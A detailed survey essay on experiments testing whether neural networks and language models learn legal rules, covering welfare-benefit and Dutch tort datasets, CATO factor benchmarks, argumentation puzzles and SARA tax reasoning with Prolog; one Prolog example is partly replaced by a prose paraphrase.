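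The networks could score 99% without learning all six conditions because an ineligible claim usually failed several at once. Suppose a network checks four conditions and assumes that the other two hold. It correctly rejects the 800 claims that Bench-Capon built to fail one of those four. The remaining 400 ineligible claims were built to fail one of the two conditions it ignores, but their random values also break each of the other four about half the time. Each of the four checks therefore catches about half of the claims still left, which leaves about 25 errors in 2,400 claims.

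Bench-Capon's assumption that a random claimant meets each condition half the time is cautious, because some conditions are probably met less often. If each contribution is equally likely to have been paid or missed, a random claimant meets the contributions condition only 6 times in 32. If capital varies evenly up to £10,000, about three claimants in ten are below the limit. At these rates, a program that ignored age and distance would make about six errors in 2,400 claims and score 99.8%.

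When Bench-Capon tested the networks on claims that failed only one condition, their scores fell to between 72% and 77%. If half of those claims were eligible, as in the training data, a network that ignored exactly two conditions would have scored about 83%. The networks therefore probably handled at least one more condition badly, plausibly the one about contributions. Steging, Renooij and colleagues, in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, describe a rule-learning program that reached high accuracy on the same kind of claims with a theory that left contributions out.

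Bench-Capon next trained the networks on claims in which each ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. The three-layer network never got much above 80%, but the other two reached 98% on the single-failure test. These two now got the five-year difference between men and women right, though they accepted both sexes 15 years too early, and they switched at 40 miles instead of 50. The one-layer network scored 99.25% on the original test both before and after this retraining, so its accuracy there did not show that it had learned more of the rule.

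The drawback of this repair, as Bench-Capon points out, is that one has to know the conditions to build such claims. He suggests that real claims may resemble them, because people mostly apply when they have some chance of qualifying, so those who fail tend to fail narrowly. That may be true of benefits, but criminal judgments are much less helpful because they include hardly any cases in which an element is missing, as An and colleagues' tests on Chinese charges showed.

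### More cases or better cases

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with current software, set the distance at 50 miles, and averaged every result over 50 runs. They also tried 50,000 training claims, in case the original networks had simply seen too few. The results for one hidden layer are typical:

| Training claims | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age condition alone | Distance condition alone |
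|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A model that always answered "not eligible" would score 57.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test. Training on more than twenty times as many ordinary claims raised the distance score by 14 points, while training on the same number of better-chosen claims raised it by 36.

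Such networks can learn the age and distance conditions. When Steging and colleagues simplified the benefit by removing the other four conditions and the irrelevant numbers, the networks learned both almost perfectly, even from ordinary claims. In the full version, the other conditions had obscured these two.

Checking which inputs a network uses does not always reveal the legal conditions it has failed to learn. Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested this in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the input features. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary claims, SHAP exposed the problem, because sex and patient type were missing from the most influential features. The network trained on 50,000 ordinary claims used the right facts but combined them wrongly. SHAP gave patient type and distance a high influence, yet the network was right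 only 64% of the time when the distance condition decided the claim.

### Dutch tort law

The benefit is fictional and its conditions are independent of one another. Steging and colleagues therefore applied the method to a real rule, Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code, which determine when a person must repair damage caused to someone else. They turned the rule into a formula, where $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not":

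$\text{duty} \iff c_1 \land c_2 \land c_3 \land c_4 \land c_5$

$c_1 = \text{cause}$

$c_2 = \text{fault} \lor \text{law} \lor \text{opinion}$

$c_3 = \text{unwritten} \lor (\text{statute} \land \lnot\text{justified}) \lor (\text{right} \land \lnot\text{justified})$

$c_4 = \text{damage}$

$c_5 = \lnot(\text{statute} \land \lnot\text{purpose})$

There must be damage ($c_4$), and the act must have caused it ($c_1$). The act must be imputable to the person ($c_2$), either because it was his fault or because the law or common opinion makes him answerable for it. It must also be unlawful ($c_3$), meaning that it broke an unwritten rule of proper conduct, a statutory duty or someone's right. Grounds of justification can excuse only the last two here, although in the article itself they can excuse all three. If the act broke a statute, that statute must be meant to prevent this kind of damage ($c_5$).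 For example, a shop that opens without a fire certificate breaks the law, but it need not compensate a rival for lost customers if the law is only meant to prevent fires. If Harker had carelessly wrecked Pell's bicycle in Utrecht, the answers for cause, damage, fault and right would all be "yes", and he would have to pay.

The formula uses ten yes/no features, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible cases. Cause and damage must both be "yes". The three features for imputability have eight combinations, seven of which satisfy $c_2$, and the remaining five features have 32 combinations, 16 of which satisfy both $c_3$ and $c_5$. A duty to repair therefore exists in $7 \times 16 = 112$ cases and not in the other 912. A condition is visible in the outcomes only when it decides a case alone, and the conditions differ greatly in how often they do:

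| Why there is no duty | Possible cases | Expected among 250 negative training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only causation is missing | 112 | 31 |
| Only damage is missing | 112 | 31 |
| Only unlawfulness is missing | 56 | 15 |
| Only the statute's purpose is wrong | 42 | 12 |
| Only imputability is missing | 16 | 4 |
| Two or more conditions fail | 574 | 157 |

Imputability rarely decides a case because there are three ways to satisfy it, and it fails only when all three are absent.

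Steging and colleagues published the tort-law results separately in a short conference paper. They trained networks on either 5,000 or 500 cases, half of them with a duty to repair, and built separate tests for unlawfulness (168 cases) and imputability (128 cases). In both versions of the study they call $c_2$ "unlawfulness" and $c_3$ "imputability", which seems to be a slip. The article's wording and the test sizes both indicate that $c_2$ is imputability, since varying its three features while the other conditions hold gives the 112 positive and 16 negative cases in the imputability test. The tests are named correctly.

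| Trained on | Balanced test | All 1,024 cases | Unlawfulness test | Imputability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, one hidden layer | 98.5% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| 500 cases, two hidden layers | 99.0% | 98.3% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| 500 cases, three hidden layers | 98.2% | 96.8% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| 5,000 cases, one or two hidden layers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 cases, three hidden layers | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
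| *Always answering "duty"* | 50% | 10.9% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| *The formula without imputability* | 99.1% | 98.4% | 100% | 87.5% |

The last two rows follow from the formula. A program that applied Dutch law without the imputability condition would score 99.1% on the balanced test, slightly better than any network trained on 500 cases, so the test can't show whether a network has learned that condition.

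Scores above 90% on the imputability test are less impressive than they look, because always answering "duty" would score 87.5%. The networks gave the right answer whenever there was a duty, so nearly all their errors fell on the 16 cases without one. The three-layer network, which scored 91.45%, got about 11 of those 16 wrong, and the two-layer network, which scored 94.38%, got about seven wrong.

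Steging and colleagues give a higher error rate. They report that the three-layer network's average output on the negative imputability cases was 0.875, where 0 would be correct, and conclude that it wrongly found a duty in 87.5% of them. The longer version repeats this number, but it does not fit their accuracies, because 14 errors out of 16 would give an accuracy of 89.1%. Even if the network had answered exactly 1 in the 11 cases it got wrong and just under 0.5 in the others, its average output would be only about 0.84. Since 0.875 is also the share of positive cases in the test, it may be a copying error. The corrected rate of about 68% still supports their conclusion that the network largely ignored imputability.

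The best evidence against this criticism is that the networks trained on 5,000 cases learned the rule almost perfectly. But their training data contained all 1,024 possible cases, so a lookup table would do just as well, as Steging and colleagues point out. The result shows that such networks can represent the rule, including its exceptions, but not that they can infer it from incomplete data. The poor results with 500 cases are largely due to the data, since four examples give a network little to learn from. In a court's records, the rare combinations may be missing.

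A lawyer doesn't need even four examples, because the article requires the act to be imputable, but networks trained only on outcomes are not given that text. Steging and colleagues recommend finding the weak conditions with separate tests and then adjusting the training data, as they did for the benefit. This is harder with real texts. Wang and colleagues used much the same remedy with matched pairs of Chinese cases, and their models seem to have learned to spot the edits.

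### Comparing precedents by their factors

The conditions of the Dutch rule combine in a fixed way, whereas a court has to weigh factors against one another. CATO, a tutoring program that succeeded HYPO, describes American trade-secrets cases with 26 factors. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), thirteen favour the plaintiff and thirteen favour the defendant. For example, it favours the plaintiff if the defendant knew the information was confidential, and it favours the defendant if the plaintiff took no security measures.

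CATO also arranges the factors in a hierarchy. Factors support or weaken intermediate concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice of confidentiality, and these concerns bear on legal issues, such as whether there was a confidential relationship. The hierarchy determines which differences between two cases matter. If the precedent contains a fact that the new case lacks, a lawyer can play down the difference only by pointing to another fact that serves the same purpose under the same concern or issue.

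In these programs, experts supplied the rules for combining factors, and for a long time people also had to code the factors in each case by hand. Santosh and colleagues describe a later system, SMILE + IBP, that used text classifiers learned from data to find the factors, then passed them to a model of the legal issues that was not learned from data.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested whether language models can combine legal conditions. The team included Kevin Ashley, who built HYPO, and Matthias Grabmair. The researchers generated pairs of cases with four CATO factors each, gave them to the models as lists of factors, and used a program to compute the correct answers. Each of the three tasks had 253 examples.

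In the first task, the model had to list the distinctions, which are the differences that make the precedent a poor guide. A distinction is either a factor that helped the precedent's winner and is absent from the new case, or a factor that favours the precedent's loser and is present only in the new case. Suppose a plaintiff lost the precedent because it had taken no security measures. In the new case, the plaintiff also took none and had waived confidentiality, but the defendant knew the information was confidential. The defendant's knowledge is the only distinction.

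In the second task, the model received the hierarchy and had to judge one distinction. A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it supports a concern or issue for which the other case has no effective support, and play it down if the other case has alternative support for some concern or issue. Support is effective if every link from the factor upwards is strong, or if a link is weak but no opposing factor has a strong path to the same point. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent can't play it down. The defendant's knowledge is significant because nothing in the precedent showed notice of confidentiality. In the third task, the model had to find all the significant distinctions between two cases and got credit only if its whole list was correct.

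| Model | List the distinctions | Judge one distinction | Find all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100% | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Scores in the last column are lower partly because a model must get the whole list of distinctions right. Zhang and colleagues discuss a pair of cases with four distinctions. If Qwen3 judged each one correctly 79% of the time, independently, it would get all four right 38% of the time, close to its actual 34%. This can't explain GPT-5's result. At 92% per distinction, it should get four right 72% of the time, and even eight, the most that two cases with four factors each could contain, 52% of the time. Either the pairs in the third task were harder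 or GPT-5 made more mistakes when it had to carry out the whole procedure unaided.

They describe one such error, in which gpt-oss-120b called it significant that the two parties' products were identical. It failed to account for the fact that the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supported the same issue through a different concern.

The definitions are also inconsistent. In their worked example, Zhang and colleagues look for alternative support in the new case, but they instruct the models to look in the other case, which in that example is the precedent. Both approaches give the same answer there, but they would differ if the new case had a second fact showing notice and the precedent had none. The answer key seems to follow the instructions, so the scores are probably sound, unless the sample answer given to the models contained the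 same slip.

The study takes its title from its finding that models wrote longer reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On the second task, GPT-5's reasoning was 45% longer before wrong answers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern on both harder tasks. Hard questions also naturally lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, which may explain the finding. Reasoning raised Qwen3's score on the second task from 30% to 79%.

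The test measures how reliably a model follows explicit rules through a diagram. It requires no knowledge of trade-secrets law, and a short program gets every answer right. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary legal work may hide a weakness in this skill, because a model can adapt arguments it has already seen. They may be right, but lawyers don't compare cases by such rigid rules.

A model that reads an ordinary case must also recognise the factors in the text. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for them inside three small language models. They had a model write 6,992 short passages that each expressed a CATO factor and 901 that expressed none, then trained probes to detect each factor from the small models' internal numbers. The probes detected all 26 factors almost perfectly. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did nearly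 as well, so the result doesn't show that the models had formed a legal concept beyond the wording.

Zhang and Ashley also broke the internal numbers down into tens of thousands of simpler features and looked for the single feature that best identified each factor. In two of the three models, the same feature best identified both "the information was available from public sources" and "the plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum". It probably responds to publicity in general. Both factors favour the defendant, but for different reasons, since only the second involves something the plaintiff did.

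### Negligence cases on appeal

Real judgments that experts have marked up are much scarcer than artificial cases. *AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) contains 471 American negligence cases, mostly appeals, from Arkansas, Illinois and New Mexico. Negligence is structured like the Dutch rule: the defendant must have owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused damage. Three final-year law students at Oxford marked the facts, the procedural history, the relevant precedents, the court's application of the law and the outcome in each case. They also recorded which of 36 legal concepts applied.

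Three language models then had to predict whether the higher court affirmed the earlier decision, reversed it or did some of each. The scores are weighted F1:

| Input | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and procedural history | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus precedents | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus application of the law | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

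With the facts alone, the models scored somewhat above the roughly 0.33 that always answering "affirm" would give. Adding the precedents did not help. This is weak evidence that models can't reason from precedent, because the precedents often appeared as little more than citations, which a lawyer would look up. When Sesodia and colleagues asked two of the models to summarise the cited cases, the models could rarely state what the courts had decided. Tippett and colleagues' model did predict outcomes from citations, but it had been trained on cases with known results.

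The models also failed to identify the 36 concepts better than chance. Sesodia and colleagues therefore combined the concepts into three groups: duty of care, breach of duty and contributory negligence (the claimant's own carelessness). The models then did clearly better than chance on contributory negligence but worse on duty of care. Sesodia and colleagues suspect that the models confused concepts the parties argued about with concepts the court found to be present. Nearly every negligence case discusses a duty of care.

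The prediction task shows little about how the models combine the elements, because the label records whether the court affirmed or reversed, not whether the defendant was negligent. A court that finds no breach will affirm if the defendant won below and reverse if the claimant did. A court may also reverse because the trial judge admitted evidence that should have been excluded, even if every element was present. Testing how a model combines the elements would require asking it for a finding on each one and then checking whether its conclusion follows from those findings.

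### Witnesses who accuse each other of lying

Arguments in court also combine by defeating one another. One witness supports a claim, another undermines her, and a third undermines the second, which restores the first witness's credibility. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, turned this pattern into puzzles of adjustable length. In the simplest kind, Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, and so on. The model must decide whether to believe that the train is late. The puzzle's only rule is to trust a witness unless someone testifies that she is lying.

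No one challenges the last witness in the chain, so her accusation succeeds, the one before it fails, and the results alternate back to Alice. The answer is "yes" if the number of witnesses, including Alice, is odd, and "no" otherwise. In the harder kind, several chains of accusations attack Alice separately. If Bob and Charlie both call her a liar and Dan calls Charlie a liar, Charlie's accusation fails but Bob's succeeds, so the answer is "no". In general, the answer is "yes" only if every chain attacking Alice has an even number of witnesses, not counting Alice.

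Because a program generates the puzzles with varying names and statements, a model can't have memorised the answers. Steging and colleagues used 2,500 puzzles with one chain of up to 25 witnesses, and 2,540 with up to 15 witnesses in one or more chains. They also shuffled the order of the statements in the second set. The table gives accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is chance):

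| Model | One chain | Several chains | Several chains, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77%, 0.57 | 87%, 0.49 | 90%, 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 72%, 0.48 | 52%, 0.24 | 75%, 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65%, 0.30 | 46%, 0.14 | 76%, 0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60%, 0.21 | 58%, 0.17 | 79%, 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59%, 0.20 | 34%, 0.10 | 62%, 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54%, 0.08 | 75%, 0.21 | 83%, 0.21 |
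| *Always answering "no"* | 48%, 0 | 91%, 0 | 91%, 0 |

When a puzzle had several chains, every model was less accurate than always answering "no". The models tended to accept Alice's testimony when they should not have. In the puzzle with Bob, Charlie and Dan, GPT-4o followed the longest chain from Alice to Dan but left out Bob, and concluded that the train was late. When Steging and colleagues put Dan's statement first and Alice's last, it answered correctly. It seems to have relied on whatever came first, though the order of the testimony should make no difference.

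The puzzle's rule can also be read literally, as telling the reader to stop believing Alice as soon as anyone accuses her, even if the accuser is a liar. On this reading the answer is "no" whenever there is an accusation. This ambiguity doesn't explain the models' typical error, which was to answer "yes" where both readings require "no".

These models date from 2024, and one of them, o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained specifically for reasoning, already did much better. It solved all 75 single-chain puzzles it tried, sometimes by using the pattern of odd and even numbers. On 262 puzzles with several chains that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong, it got 92% right. The published precision and recall seem to be swapped, but together with the accuracy they imply that o1-preview made 22 errors, and that each time it concluded that Alice should be believed although an accusation against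 her still stood.

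## Applying a statute to stated facts

Each witness puzzle came with a one-sentence rule, but a tax statute spreads its rules over many subsections that refer to one another. A reader has to find the relevant rules, check their conditions and exceptions, and then often do a calculation. Researchers use the term statutory reasoning for deriving an answer by applying the text of a statute to stated facts. Tax law suits experiments on statutory reasoning because most questions have one right answer. The researchers also write the facts themselves, which avoids leakage.

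### A tax bill as a program

Suppose that Alice married in 2012, divorced in 2017 and had a taxable income of $30,000 in 2018. Under section 7703 of the US tax code, a person legally separated from a spouse under a decree of divorce does not count as married. In the version of section 1(c) that researchers use, an unmarried person with a taxable income between $22,100 and $53,500 owes $3,315 plus 28% of the income above $22,100. In Prolog, a programming language made up of rules and facts, a simplified version looks like this:

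A tax statute can be applied to stated facts by writing its provisions as logical rules. Under one such set of rules, a person is married in a given year if their wedding took place in or before that year and no decree had separated them by the end of it. A person who is not married and whose income that year is more than $22,100 but not more than $53,500 owes $3,315 plus 28% of the income above $22,100. Calculating the tax therefore requires first working out the person's marital status from the dates of any wedding and decree.

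wedding(alice, 2012).
decree(alice, 2017).
income(alice, 2018, 30000).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "cannot be proved". The first three statements are the statute and the last three are Alice's case. Given the question `tax(alice, 2018, T)`, Prolog works backwards from the rule for tax. The rule first requires that Prolog be unable to prove that Alice was married in 2018. Her wedding was in 2012, but the 2017 decree makes `separated` true, so the proof fails and the condition is met. Her income is in the range the rule covers, so the tax is $3,315 + 0.28 × $7,900 = $5,527.

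Anyone can check each step of this answer, but the program has two weaknesses. If the person who typed in the facts left out the decree, Prolog would treat Alice as married without warning, because it can't prove that she was separated. The rules are also easy to get slightly wrong. If Alice remarried in 2019, this program would still treat her as unmarried in 2020, because her old decree counts as a separation forever.

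### Nine sections of the tax code

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, turned questions like Alice's into a test called SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment. They took nine sections of the federal tax code, on tax rates, marital status, dependants, deductions and employment, cut very specific rules, such as those about sailors, and edited the rest so that the sections refer only to one another. For each subsection they wrote one short story to which it applies and one to which it does not, which gave 276 yes/no cases. They made another 100 cases, which ask how much tax somebody owes, by combining random pairs of yes/no cases and removing the inconsistencies by hand.

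About 50 of SARA's subsections contain an exception or an instruction to substitute one term for another, 62 refer to time, and 55 require arithmetic. SARA was designed to avoid ambiguous wording, so it tests deduction and contains little open texture.

Holzenberger and colleagues then translated the nine sections and all the cases into Prolog by hand, and the program answered every question correctly. This shows that the answers follow from the text, given a little common knowledge, such as the fact that death ends a marriage. It does not show how well such a program copes with new cases, since the same team wrote the questions, the rules and the coded facts.

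The statistical models did no better than guessing. The researchers trained several of them on 176 yes/no cases and tested them on the other 100, half of which had the answer "yes". A BERT classifier that saw the story and the question but not the statute scored highest, at 55%. With the statute it got 49%, or 53% when they also adjusted part of BERT itself. The margin of error on 100 questions is about plus or minus eight points, so none of these scores differs clearly from 50%. The same set-up reached 73.6% on a standard collection of entailment questions, in which the model decides whether one text implies another, so the code worked. For the tax amounts, an answer counted as right if it was within $5,000 or 10% of the correct one, whichever was larger. The best model got five of the 20 test cases right, compared with four for always answering $11,023.

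The year after, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2021), in *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges*, split the task into four steps modelled on how a Prolog programmer works. The model has to:

1. find the placeholders in a subsection, such as "a taxpayer" and "the taxable year";
2. work out which placeholders refer to the same person or thing;
3. extract the logical links between subsections;
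4. fill in the placeholders from the story and decide whether the subsection applies.

People did step 3, and the model for step 4 received the correct results of all the earlier steps. Its best version still scored only 59% on the yes/no questions. SARA's cases come in pairs, and each pair is a small changed-fact test. The model gave both stories the same answer in 39 of the 50 pairs, which guarantees one right answer per pair. It got both right in ten of the other 11 pairs.

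Holzenberger and Van Durme suggest that the model was guessing on 39 pairs and understood ten. The ten are unlikely to be luck, because a model that assigned opposite answers at random to 11 pairs would get at least ten right less than 1% of the time. But this version did not use the links between subsections, and adding them lowered the score to 51%, so the improvement can't have come from following how the rules fit together.

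### Statutes made of invented words

Language models could attempt SARA without training on it. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, put the 100 yes/no test questions to OpenAI's GPT-3 in ten ways. The best score, 71%, came from a prompt that contained the relevant section of the statute and no solved examples. That figure is probably a little too high, since they picked the best of ten settings on the same 100 questions. Telling the model to think step by step lowered this score to 65%, though it helped in some other settings. Without the text of the statute, scores ranged from 38% to 57%.

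The model also had some knowledge of the tax code, much of it wrong. One answer described section 152(d)(2)(A) as covering brothers and sisters, but that subparagraph covers children. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues showed the model the bare text of the nine SARA sections, it named eight correctly, compared with 13% of 530 sections from across federal law. A right answer on SARA might therefore come from memory of the real statute.

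To rule this out, they wrote a program that generates statutes from invented words. In one, section 1001(a) defines a "rolang" as any soultratessly or any parkinse. Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly, and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as any portle or any frestes. Alexis is a portle. GPT-3 answered that section 1001(b) applies to her, which is wrong because portles appear only in (c).

GPT-3 correctly answered 78% of questions about the simplest such statutes, where guessing would give 50%, and between 66% and 77% when the statutes had more terms or more levels. Nearly all its mistakes were like the one about Alexis. In one set of 9,000 questions it made 2,272 errors, and in 2,204 of them it wrongly said that a provision applied. The model did equally well when the researchers rewrote the definitions as plain sentences, so the numbered legal layout did not cause the errors.

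When the prompt included two solved examples, accuracy on the simplest statutes rose to 100%. This suggests that the wording of the question caused some of the earlier errors. Alexis is a rolang, and section 1001(b) is part of the definition of a rolang, so a reader could think the section "applies" to her in a loose sense. Scores ranged from 52% to 77% depending on how the question was worded, and the two examples make the intended meaning clear. Misunderstanding the question does not explain the errors on larger statutes, where accuracy was 81% even with the examples. In one of those errors, the model looked up subsection (b)(2) instead of (c)(2).

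### Recognising the test

GPT-3's scores are out of date. By 2025, several models had answered more than 90% of SARA's yes/no questions correctly. But SARA has been online since 2020, so contamination is a risk here too.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, looked for contamination with a multiple-choice quiz. In its first round, a model sees four slightly reworded versions of a SARA case and a fifth option, "none of the provided options", which is correct. This round reveals which letters the model tends to pick anyway. In the second round, the original case replaces one of the reworded versions, in a position that the model seldom picked before. The measure of contamination is

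$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

where $p_o$ is how often the model picks the original and $p_e$ is how often it picked that position when the original was not there. If a model chose option C 10% of the time in the first round and 64% of the time once the original stood there, $\kappa$ would be 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6.

By the most cautious version of this measure, contamination was 90.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-4o. Models with higher contamination tended to answer more of the yes/no questions correctly, but this relation holds mainly between weak and strong models. GPT-5.1, with 46.9% contamination, answered more of them correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 77.8%. Someone who has never seen SARA might also guess which wording is the original, since "is equal to $0" sounds more natural than "is equivalent to $0". The researchers had a model write the variants and told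 it to avoid odd wording, which should reduce such cues. If any remain, stronger models are probably better at using them, and would then score higher on both the quiz and SARA without having memorised anything.

### Changed rules and changed incomes

Changing the test is a better way to find out whether memory matters. Kordjamshidi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to alter the numbers in both the text and the Prolog code of the statutes, and checked the new rules by hand. This is a new-rule test, because the old answers no longer hold. They also changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30% either way, both separately and in combination with the new rules. They computed the new answers by running the Prolog program, and made false claims by shifting the correct amount by about 1% to 5%. They also paraphrased the 172 yes/no cases that need no calculation, without changing the facts or answers.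 They call the whole collection SARA+.

Twelve models, all released in 2024 and 2025, answered the questions in two ways. In the first, the model read the statute, the case and the question, and answered directly. In the second, the model only translated the case into Prolog facts. The Prolog program then applied the rules that Holzenberger and colleagues had coded by hand, with the numbers updated where necessary.

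The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine of the models. In each cell, the first figure is for the original questions and the second is for those where both the rules and the cases changed. The yes/no questions are the 100 that need a calculation. A tax amount counts as correct only if it is exactly right.

| Model | Contamination | Yes/no, direct | Yes/no, Prolog | Tax amount, direct | Tax amount, Prolog |
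|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | not given | 98 → 73 | 95 → 95 | 80 → 74 | 83 → 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5% | 99 → 75 | 98 → 98 | 81 → 73 | 88 → 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8% | 95 → 71 | 97 → 97 | 73 → 71 | 81 → 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 96 → 70 | 96 → 93 | 73 → 62 | 88 → 85 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.2% | 95 → 85 | 90 → 96 | 49 → 34 | 90 → 82 |
| o4-mini | 56.6% | 97 → 79 | 93 → 96 | 59 → 43 | 85 → 70 |
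| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 97 → 73 | 96 → 94 | 82 → 66 | 83 → 77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 80 → 84 | 94 → 84 | 42 → 32 | 81 → 81 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 80 → 80 | 92 → 80 | 10 → 15 | 82 → 80 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflates the published scores, and that language models are more dependable at translating into logic than at reasoning. In the clearest example, GPT-5's direct yes/no score fell from 98% to 73%, while its score through Prolog stayed at 95%.

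### What caused the fall

The best evidence that memorization caused the fall in scores is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two least contaminated models in the table, did not lose points on the yes/no questions. They should have if the changed questions were simply harder. It is unclear, though, how GPT-4o got 80% on the yes/no questions in the first place, since it calculated only 10% of the tax amounts correctly. Either the yes/no questions involve much simpler sums, or GPT-4o answered many of them without doing the calculation.

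Memorisation explains other results less well. When the cases were paraphrased, no model lost more than three points. GPT-5 scored 90% before and after, and GPT-5.2 improved from 86% to 92%. A model that depended on remembering the wording should have done worse, although it might still recognise a paraphrased case. The quiz also doesn't predict which models lose most. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared much more contaminated than GPT-5.1, but it lost two points on the tax amounts while GPT-5.1 lost 16.

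The losses are also suspiciously similar across models. On the original yes/no questions, the nine strongest of the twelve models scored between 95% and 99%. They scored between 83% and 86% when only the cases changed, and between 83% and 85% when only the rules changed. Contamination among those that took the quiz ranged from 47% to 90%, so if memory explained the losses, they should have varied more. It seems more likely that nearly every model got the same dozen or so changed questions wrong.

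One possible reason is that the changed questions require more precision. To reject a claim that is 2% too high, a model has to get the calculation exactly right, whereas a rough estimate is enough if the claim is far off. Another possible reason is that the answer key came from the changed Prolog code. If the text and the code disagreed after the changes, a model reading the text would lose points, but the Prolog route would not, because it uses the same code. The manual check makes large discrepancies unlikely, but a few would be enough to matter here.

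The comparison between the two routes is unequal because the model that answers directly has to read the statute, whereas the one that translates gets a correct statute that experts have already coded. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the rules, they changed the code too, so the translating model's job stayed exactly the same. Its steady score after the change therefore reflects Prolog much more than the model. If Congress amended the tax code, someone would have to recode the statute before this route could work.

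Scores through Prolog weren't always stable either. On the tax amounts, o1's score fell from 79% to 66% when only the rules changed, and o4-mini's fell from 85% to 69%. The Prolog translations may have varied from one run to the next, or contained mistakes that didn't matter under the old rules. When the case texts changed too, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did no better on the yes/no questions through Prolog than by answering directly.

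Prolog's advantage depends on the kind of question. It is large for tax amounts, and of the objections above, only the one about expert coding applies to it. GPT-4o got 10% of the amounts right when answering directly and 82% when Prolog did the reasoning and arithmetic. On yes/no questions that need no calculation, direct answering was better, with 90% against 81% for GPT-5 and 92% against 80% for Gemini 3 Pro. To translate "Bob is Alice's son" into Prolog, the model must follow the coders' convention for which name comes first, and the wrong order gives a wrong answer even if the model has understood the sentence.

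### Programs that decline to answer

The main drawback of the Prolog approach is that experts must code the rules, so it matters whether a model can write them too. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested this on SARA's 100 tax amounts. Their system abstained and sent the taxpayer to a professional if the Prolog program failed to run or took longer than ten seconds. Some versions also abstained unless two separate attempts agreed to the dollar.

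The table shows how many of the 100 answers were correct, wrong and withheld:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48 / 52 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 |
| Two direct answers that agree | 42 / 13 / 45 | 41 / 17 / 42 | 73 / 9 / 18 |
| Model writes rules and facts in Prolog | 39 / 31 / 30 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
| Model writes only the facts | 87 / 8 / 5 | 81 / 13 / 6 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
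| Direct answer and facts-only answer agree | 47 / 0 / 53 | 51 / 5 / 44 | 71 / 5 / 24 |

Writing the rules helped o3 a great deal and hurt the other two. GPT-5 got 53 of 66 answers right this way (80%), compared with 76 of 100 when it answered directly, so it gave fewer correct answers and was hardly more reliable when it did answer. Solving each case twice and comparing the results was better on both counts, so a model can abstain without a solver. The solver's particular advantage, which Jurayj and colleagues stress, is that an auditor can read the program and know that it produced the answer. An auditor can't be sure of that with the explanation a model writes alongside a direct answer.

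With the expert-coded rules, all three models got more than 80 cases right. For each question, the prompt also included Prolog translations of the five most similar of the other 99 tax cases, as picked by another model. SARA's tax cases were built by combining pairs of yes/no cases, so some of these five may share half their story with the question. The translating model could then copy part of the answer's code, which would not happen with a real taxpayer.

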